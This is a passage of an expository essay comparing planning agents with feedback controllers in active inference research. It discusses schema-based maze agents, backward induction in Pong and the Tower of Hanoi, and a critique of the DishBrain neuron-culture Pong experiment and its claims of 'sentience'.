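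In another test, one room had unreliable observations, and the agent took a longer route to avoid it. This detour does depend on the ambiguity term in $G$. However, the agent already knew how reliable its observations were in each room. The method is also sensitive to noise. When 80% of observations showed a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the regions broke into disconnected pieces and the agent got stuck or went in loops.

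### Reusing an abstract structure

Knowing the rooms of one maze helps little in another. A schema is a more abstract structure that an agent can carry over to a new situation. An animal that had already learned the order XXYXYY from the bird's song could reuse it for a second bird whose song has the same order but different notes. It would have to learn only the eight notes of the two phrases, which takes 11.1 nats, whereas a flat list of the new song would take 33.3.

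Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, tested this idea on a task that El-Gaby and colleagues had designed for rodents. The animal has to visit four places, A, B, C and D, in a repeating order to get rewards. The places change between blocks of trials, but the four-step cycle stays the same. Rodents that know the task head for A soon after they first find D in a new arrangement, even though they have never made that journey for a reward.

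The simulated agent receives the colour of the tile it is on and a reward signal. Its lower level is a map of the maze, which it learns before the task begins. The upper level learns the cycle of four goals. A separate table connects each goal to a place on the map, and the agent relearns only this table in each new block. The output is the next place to visit, which the lower level uses as its destination.

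Van de Maele and colleagues ran 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each and compared five agents:

| Agent | Training of the upper level before the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema, learned beforehand | 50,000 random steps in one block | Near-optimal in all 40 blocks |
| Schema, learned during the task | None | Near-optimal in all 40 blocks |
| No schema, 40 blocks | 400,000 steps | Similar average, but failed in 3 blocks |
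| No schema, 20 blocks | 200,000 steps | Generalised poorly to the other 20 blocks |
| Random choice of goals | None | Worst |

These baselines are better than those in the other studies because all five agents had the same map and the same two levels, and differed only in how the upper level worked. The results are good evidence that separating the order of the goals from their locations speeds up learning. The agents without a schema had to store a separate cycle for every arrangement of goals.

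In a harder version, B and D were at the same place, so the agent had to remember where it had come from to know where to go next. The basic schema agents struggled, but performed near-optimally when they could use two copies of each upper-level state. In another version, the agent could keep several tables of locations and add a new one whenever its observations became too improbable. This agent learned faster in arrangements it had encountered before.

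The agent can therefore decide when it needs a new table, but not when it needs a new schema or a third level. Van de Maele and colleagues note that their examples use only one schema. An animal that moved from a cycle of four places to a different kind of task would first have to recognise that its schema no longer applied.

### What the designer supplies

All of these programs learn part of their structure, and none of them starts from nothing.

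| Method | What the agent learns | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalising model with goals | Groups, states, transitions and number of levels | Actions, reward and punishment signals, limits on group size, and backward search from the goals |
| Successor representation | Transitions, regions, and routes between them | Actions, preferences, number of regions and levels, and the scoring rule |
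| Schemas | The map, the order of the goals and their locations | Actions, the reward signal, both levels, the number of copies of each state, and the rule for choosing goals |

An agent could in principle use evidence to learn that its actions affect what happens. Suppose a rat moves left or right at random ten times and always ends up on the side it moved towards. A model without actions gives each result a probability of one half, so its total surprisal is 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats. A model in which the result depends on the action has only two entries to learn, one for each action, so its total surprisal is 2 ln 2, or 1.4 nats. The evidence favours the second model, so the rat can learn B, its transition probabilities, from experience.

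The rat cannot learn to plan in the same way. If one rat consults its model before acting and another has the same model but moves at random, their models explain these ten observations equally well. The observations therefore give the rat no reason to compare actions before choosing one, and they don't determine which result it should want.

The arcade game illustrates this gap. During the first two phases, the program only learns to predict what happens under random play. In the third, Friston and colleagues turn the model into an agent by specifying that it can control the top-level transitions. They also supply the procedure that searches for the shortest route to a goal. The model itself barely changes, but it plays the game only after this step.

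The designers of these systems built in the ability to plan, but learning can determine which steps an agent plans with and which tactics it finds. The successor agent treated doorways as subgoals without being told to. After further compression of its model, the arcade agent sometimes hit targets that gave no reward in order to keep the ball in play, which nobody had programmed it to do.

### Planning as an elaboration of older control loops

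In animals, natural selection would have to supply what the programmers supplied. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2022), in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and active inference*, propose that planning circuits evolved from simpler control loops. Their account starts with a reflex-like loop that keeps a bodily quantity within limits. Evolution could then have extended the loop so that it acted before a disturbance arrived, and duplicated it to control different kinds of behaviour. Later additions would have given the animal's model more levels and let it predict further into the future.

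This account is attractive because each stage could have helped the animal that had it. A burrowing animal that warms up before a cold night has an advantage even if it cannot compare going out with staying in. A planning system cannot evolve by natural selection if its early versions are useless, so any evolutionary explanation needs a sequence of stages that are each useful.

Some anatomy fits the account. The loops described earlier, which run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back, resemble one another even though some deal with movements and others with motives. We would expect this resemblance if evolution had copied an older loop and given the copy a new function. But similar circuits could also have evolved because the same layout is efficient for several kinds of choice, and the anatomy of one species can't show which kind of loop came first.

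Recordings from rodents performing the four-goal task are less direct evidence. El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in the medial frontal cortex that track progress towards the next goal. The schema agent produced a similar signal from its estimate of the distance to the goal. But Van de Maele and colleagues note that the agent's signal tracks only distance, while the rodents' cells stretch or compress their activity to fit journeys of different lengths. The resemblance suggests that the frontal cortex represents something like the upper level of the model, but doesn't show how that level arose.

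In the simulations, the schema agent gained a great deal from a learned upper level on top of a lower one that already worked, but the upper level was added complete, with a rule for choosing goals. An evolutionary simulation would have to begin with control loops, allow small random changes to their structure, and reward only survival. If the descendants began to compare possible actions without being programmed to, that would show that planning can evolve this way.

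The account predicts that some living animals have the older loops and act in advance of familiar disturbances, but fail when they have to choose between two routes they have never tried. Such animals would be consistent with anticipation evolving before planning, but their ancestors might also have been able to plan and lost the ability. To work out which ability appeared first, researchers would need to compare many related species.

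## What planning agents do that feedback controllers cannot

If planning evolved from simpler control loops, it must have let animals do something that the loops could not. Suppose, for example, that a feedback controller with "food" as its set-point replaces the simulated rat in the maze with the cue. Its error is 1 when it has no food and 0 when it has some. Moving from the centre to the cue leaves the error at 1, so the error does not drive the controller towards the cue.

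The controller can keep moving at random until the error disappears, much as a bacterium tumbles until it is heading towards food. If it passes the cue by accident, the cue's signal does not affect its next move, because it responds only to the food error. It eventually enters a food arm, which is empty half the time, and it cannot leave. The planner goes to the cue first because its model predicts that it will then know which arm to enter, and if the cue is reliable, it always gets the food.

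If the arms were not traps, the controller could keep choosing at random and would find the food with probability 0.5 after one try, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five. Feedback works well when an agent can undo its mistakes, but it fails when the first error comes too late to correct, as with the heater that breaks down tonight.

### Where the controller does better

Planning takes time, which matters when errors grow quickly. If a light one-metre stick with a weight on top starts to fall from a tilt of 1 degree, it will be tilted 1.05 degrees after a tenth of a second and 11.5 degrees after a full second. A reflex can correct the small tilt with a small movement, but an agent that spent a second comparing plans would face a tilt eleven times as large.

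A planner also needs a good model, because a search over plans can do only as well as its model allows (Abram Demski, *Selection vs Control*, 2019). In the maze, a rat that fully trusts the cue finds food only as often as the cue is right. If an experimenter reverses the cue, the planner goes to the wrong arm every time until it learns about the change, while the controller that ignores the cue still finds food on half its trials.

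If a planner underestimated the heat loss from a room in winter by a fifth and kept to its plan, the room would settle at 19 °C instead of 23 °C. A controller with an integral term would not need an estimate of the heat loss to reach 23 °C.

A PID controller needs only three multiplications for each new reading, while the hierarchical planner described earlier needed 3,136 evaluations for a 15-step plan. A thermostat has one task and can correct most of its mistakes, so it would gain little from the extra computation.

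### Memory and lookup tables

An engineer could try to close the gap by adding to the controller. Memory alone would not help in the maze, because a record of past trials would show only that the food is on the left half the time. The controller also needs a rule that connects the cue to a movement. A table with three entries is enough:

| What has happened so far | Next move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Go to the cue |
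| The cue pointed left | Enter the left arm |
| The cue pointed right | Enter the right arm |

An agent that looks up its moves in this table always gets the food, although it never predicts or compares anything. Someone watching it in this maze could not tell it from a planner.

The planner and the table behave differently when the agent's needs change. Suppose one arm of the maze has food and the other has water, and the cue points to the food. A planner that has always been hungry can go to the water the first time it is thirsty, because only its preferences have changed. The table would still send the agent to the food. An engineer could add entries for thirst, but each further need that can be present or absent doubles the size of the table. With ten such needs, even this small maze would require 3,072 entries.

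A table covering every possible history grows exponentially with the length of the task. If an agent can make any of ten observations at each step, the table for a 15-step task would need about 111 trillion entries. A learner can shrink the table by treating similar histories alike, but it then makes mistakes whenever two similar histories require different actions.

Something also has to produce the table's entries. Demski notes that effective controllers very often come from a search. Evolution tests designs in the real world, and an engineer may train a robot's controller in a simulator. We filled in the table above by working out what a planner would do. A lookup table can therefore match a planner on a task that someone or something has already solved, but not on a new one.

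Psychologists use this difference to test whether an animal is following a habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant in a different setting, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat then presses less before it has received the food from the lever again, it is probably using what it knows about the outcome. A rat using a table with an entry for "this food made me ill" would also press less, so the test is most informative when neither the animal nor its ancestors are likely to have met the situation before.

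### Where to draw the line

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate agents that plan from systems that only regulate themselves. In the essay that contains the argument from existence, Friston proposes temporal depth and illustrates it with viruses and vegans. Viruses adapt because those that suit their surroundings outlast their competitors. A vegan can simulate the futures that would follow from different actions and pick one, so the selection takes place within one system rather than among many. Friston also uses temporal depth to separate conscious from non-conscious systems, a much larger claim that does not follow from the ability to plan.

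He also suggests that systems with more temporal depth take longer to return to the same state. For example, he attends midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus has no yearly habits. But a long return time does not show that a system plans, because Halley's comet returns about every 76 years and does not plan.

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Their example of mere active inference is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from one beam. Each clock moves the beam slightly, and these movements gradually synchronise the pendulums. An observer could then work out the motion of one pendulum from the other, so in a weak sense each is a model of the other, with the beam as the Markov blanket. Unlike a pendulum, an agent capable of adaptive active inference can predict the results of its possible actions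 and select the one with the lowest expected free energy.

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, propose three classes of behaviour:

- Reactive behaviour makes predicted sensations come true, without anticipating what an action will lead to.
- "Sentient" behaviour selects actions by their predicted sensory consequences.
- Intentional behaviour aims at a particular future state, which may be many steps away.

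Demski instead distinguishes selection from control. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tunes the settings of a neural network, can try many options and score each one, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world, and every move counts. On this definition, the thermostat and the vegan are both controllers, but the vegan has a selection process inside. So does a chess program, which plays one game but considers many moves before making each of its own. According to *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”*, humans control by repeated search, whereas evolution is closer to the reverse, using repeated control to search.

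The table applies these distinctions to four cases. Where a source does not classify a case, we have applied its definition.

| Distinction | Thermostat | Bacterium | Insect | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates several futures (Friston) | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Adaptive active inference (Kirchhoff and colleagues) | No | Yes, as a living system | Yes, as a living system | Yes |
| Three classes (Friston and colleagues) | Reactive | Reactive | Possibly sentient | Intentional |
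| Controller with a search inside (Demski) | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

### The difficult cases

Supporters of active inference disagree about whether a bacterium needs a generative model with temporal depth. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that living systems need one because they must respond to disturbances that threaten to push their internal variables out of bounds. But a PID controller keeps a variable within bounds without such a model. A bacterium that tumbles when food gets scarcer needs a short memory to detect the change, but it doesn't need to model the future.

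Their main example has the same problem. Animals that cannot swim live near a river. Some fall in and drown, and after a few generations the survivors' descendants inherit an expectation that keeps them away from the water. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that such an animal must be able to compare the outcomes of its possible actions. But it could equally have inherited a reflex that turns it away from riverbanks, since drowning would also select for such a reflex. In Friston's terms, the animal would then be more like the virus than the vegan.

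Corcoran and colleagues use a better criterion, reserving the word "cognition" for agents that can detach themselves from the present and consider what might happen. They do so partly because a criterion based on flexible adaptation would include bacteria.

Another part of Kirchhoff and colleagues' definition is too broad even when applied only to machines. They write that adaptive active inference lets an organism modulate its coupling to its environment. The self-tuning cruise control described earlier also does this when it changes how strongly it responds to its sensors. Only the requirement to predict the consequences of actions excludes the cruise control.

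Insects are harder to classify. A desert ant can walk straight home after foraging because it keeps a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. If an experimenter moves it, it walks the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where it was picked up. The running total works much like the accumulated error in a PID controller, and the ant doesn't need to compare routes to use it. Some insects may compare actions before choosing, but complicated behaviour alone doesn't show that they do.

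The same person can plan at one moment and act by reflex at another. Friston notes that doctors can get only reflexes from an unconscious patient, which reduce surprise in the here and now. Someone who snatches a hand away from a hot pan is not comparing futures either. The distinction between planning and feedback control therefore separates ways of choosing an action more clearly than it separates kinds of creature. Demski has a similar doubt about his own distinction, which he thinks may describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. He also thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they start to search. Plants, for example, achieve complicated goals with no obvious internal representation of a target.

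### Working backwards from a goal

The intentional class depends on a planning method called backward induction. The agent needs a goal state and a record of which states can lead to which. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Mark the goal.
2. Mark every state from which one action can reach a marked state, and repeat until the agent's present state has a mark. The number of repetitions is the length of the shortest route.
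3. Rule out any action that leads to a state which had no mark one repetition earlier.
4. Choose among the remaining actions by expected free energy, move, and start again.

Suppose the burrowing animal wants to reach the meadow. From home it can go to a rock or to a stream. The stream leads to a bridge, which leads to the meadow. The rock is closer to the meadow, but a cliff separates them. The procedure marks the bridge first, then the stream, then home, so the meadow is three moves away. The rock had no mark when the stream received one, so the animal rules out the rock and goes to the stream. An animal that looked only one step ahead and preferred to be near the meadow would go to the rock and get stuck.

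The method is fast because each mark is yes or no, so there are no probabilities to multiply. This is also a weakness, because the method treats every transition above a small threshold probability as possible. If the bridge collapses half the time, the route over it still counts as possible, and the rule excludes a safer route that takes longer. A modeller could raise the threshold, but Friston and colleagues accept that the method suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of how states follow one another. They also note that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because its model of the world is not precise enough.

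### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

Friston and colleagues compared agents with and without backward induction. In the first task, a simulated agent plays Pong, moving a paddle to return a ball that bounces around a box. The agent sees 30 pixels, which all show random noise when it misses the ball. Its 40 hidden states follow one another in a fixed loop, and it starts without knowing what any of them looks like.

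The agent without goal states had no instruction to hit the ball. As it learned, it found that some states produced unpredictable pixels. It avoided these highly ambiguous states by returning the ball. In a box of 5 by 6 units, it missed every ball for the first 150 steps and then managed rallies of up to seven hits. The run lasted 512 steps, or about two minutes at about a quarter of a second per step.

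The modellers then made the box wider and shallower. The agent had to start moving earlier to reach the ball, and its rallies were shorter because it looked only one step ahead. A second agent had the same model, and its goal was to hit the ball.

| Task | Without goal states | With goal states |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, 5 by 6 | Rallies of up to 7 hits | Not reported |
| Pong, 8 by 4 | Rallies of 1 to 4 hits | Rallies of 4 to 6 after about a minute; fluent play after about three |
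| Tower of Hanoi, 100 problems | Solved only problems of up to 4 moves | Solved every problem, including some of 8 moves or more |

These results do not show that Pong requires planning. The ball and the paddle both move one unit sideways per step, so once the paddle was under the ball, it could follow the ball without delay and never miss in either box. Friston and colleagues mention a similar rule but set it aside because it isn't the behaviour that emerges in their simulation, and they did not run it as a comparison. The wider box is difficult for an agent that looks one step ahead, but a simple controller that reacts fast enough could still play well.

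The agent in the maze could sense only whether it was on a white square or a black one, and it preferred white. It explored for 256 steps and visited every new location before returning to familiar ones. Friston and colleagues then gave it a distant goal. When its preference for white squares over black ones was mild, it took a shortcut across a black square. When the preference was strong, it found a route of about 20 steps that avoided all the black squares. A controller that reduced its distance to the goal at every step would have stopped at the first wall that required a detour.

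In the Tower of Hanoi task, the player rearranges four balls on three towers to match a target arrangement. There are 360 possible arrangements, and the two agents tested each had 12 moves per problem. Both evaluated expected free energy only one step ahead, but the one that solved all 100 problems also searched backwards from the target, through up to 64 moves. Its score shows how much the backward search helps, but it is little evidence for active inference, since any standard method for finding shortest paths would also solve every problem.

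### Is reinforcement learning merely reactive?

Friston and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. Their example of a reactive agent uses Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning is "model-free", meaning the agent does not predict what its actions will lead to. The claim is reasonable for such agents, which resemble the lookup table in the maze.

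But reinforcement learning also includes model-based methods, which Friston and colleagues write select actions "after simulating possible futures". This is close to their definition of sentient behaviour. The useful distinction is therefore between agents that predict the results of their actions and agents that do not, and reinforcement learning includes both.

They give two further reasons for treating active inference as different from reinforcement learning. The first is that nobody rewarded the Pong agent. But once the agent has learned how unpredictable each state is, it chooses the action that leads to the most predictable one, and we could call the negative of unpredictability a reward without changing any of its moves. The second is that intentional agents have goals defined over hidden states, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward function. But a reward of 1 in the goal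 state and 0 elsewhere would specify the same goal.

The boundary between sentient and intentional behaviour has a similar problem, because it depends on whether an agent's preferences concern outcomes or hidden states, not on how far ahead the agent plans. A rat that searches ten moves ahead for the sight of food would be sentient, while a rat that works back two moves from a preferred location would be intentional. Most people would expect the agent that plans further to get the more demanding label.

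Leventov, who defended active inference against Byrnes, advises readers to ignore these labels and look at what each method does. He expects many people to object to calling even advanced reinforcement learning "reactive" while calling fairly simple active inference agents "sentient". This is good advice, especially for the experiment that inspired the Pong simulation.

### Neurons that play Pong

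Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to a simulated game of Pong in a system they called DishBrain. They grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on electrode arrays. *Playing Brains*, an ethical discussion of the experiment, puts the number of cells at about a million per array.

Eight electrodes stimulated the culture to indicate the ball's position. The computer moved the paddle up or down according to activity in two other regions. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable pulse for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid the unpredictable stimulation by hitting the ball.

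The main experiment compared five groups over 20-minute sessions.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Better in the last 15 minutes than in the first 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons, 9 cultures | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons, 11 cultures | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball, 20 cultures | 42 | No |
| Arrays with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

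The measure is the average number of hits per rally. The improvement had test statistics of t = 6.15 for mouse neurons and t = 10.44 for human neurons. If each test compared early and late play within the same session, the average improvement was about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse neurons and 0.9 for human neurons. If the changes were also normally distributed, about 73% of sessions with mouse neurons and 81% with human neurons would have improved. The effect on consistency is moderate to large, but the cultures did not necessarily play well.

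Human neurons finished better than all the controls, but they began significantly worse than the arrays without cells, so part of their improvement was catching up. The very small p-values in the paper probably make the result look more certain than it is, because the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures and sessions from the same culture are likely to resemble each other. The groups also differed less on other measures. For rallies of more than three hits, human neurons ended significantly ahead of the random noise but not of the other controls.

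A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation, others received silence for the same length of time, and the rest received no feedback, with the ball bouncing and play continuing. Only the cultures given unpredictable stimulation improved significantly over time, though those given silence still outperformed those given no feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for learning, and what happened after a miss also mattered.

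Kagan and colleagues also tested the free-energy explanation, using the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. But it rose even more after silence. If the cultures learned by avoiding surprise, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from noise. Kagan and colleagues caution that the entropy of the activity is not directly tied to the unpredictability of the stimulus. That may be why this prediction failed, but it also makes the successful predictions weaker evidence for the theory.

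### The dispute over "sentience"

Other scientists objected in print to the word "sentience". The 2022 paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that a self-tuning cruise control could arguably meet. In a 2023 paper, Friston, Kagan and colleagues reply that the cultures were sentient in the sense of acting on a model of the consequences of their actions. They leave open whether this has anything to do with feeling. The new definition excludes the cruise control, but the experiment did not establish that the cultures meet it. Programmers built the simulated agent to play by predicting the consequences of its moves, but the cultures could produce similar rallies in some other way.

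Some people were also unimpressed because reinforcement learning systems had played Atari games years earlier. Friston and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning cannot explain the cultures' behaviour because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding. However, psychologists usually identify rewards and punishments by their effects on behaviour, so a stimulus that follows misses and makes them less frequent is a punishment, regardless of why it works.

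The experiment gives good evidence that the cultures learned from feedback, but the task doesn't require planning. To return the ball, a culture only needs more activity in one motor region when the ball is high and more in the other when it is low. That connection could form through a simple process in which unpredictable stimulation changes the links between neurons and predictable stimulation leaves them mostly unchanged. Links that cause misses would then keep changing, and links that cause hits would tend to last. This is close to the reorganisation that Powers proposed for his controllers. It could also explain why the cultures learned less from silence than from noise, if silence disturbs the links less. Nobody has shown that the cultures learn this way, but the published results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit planning.

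In a caption to a video of the game, Kagan and colleagues note that the paddle often moves to where the ball will return before the ball has reached the back wall, which might suggest planning. They present this as an example and do not report how often it happened or whether the controls did the same. Even if the paddle does this reliably, a learned link between the ball's early path and a later paddle position would explain it without planning, as with the animal that warms up at dusk.

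A test of planning would need a game in which following the ball fails. The paddle might first have to move away from the ball to reveal where the next one will appear, like the rat leaving the food arms to look at the cue. Experimenters could let a culture learn the parts of such a game separately and then see whether it combines them correctly on the first attempt. If it needed many misses first, it would still be learning from feedback.
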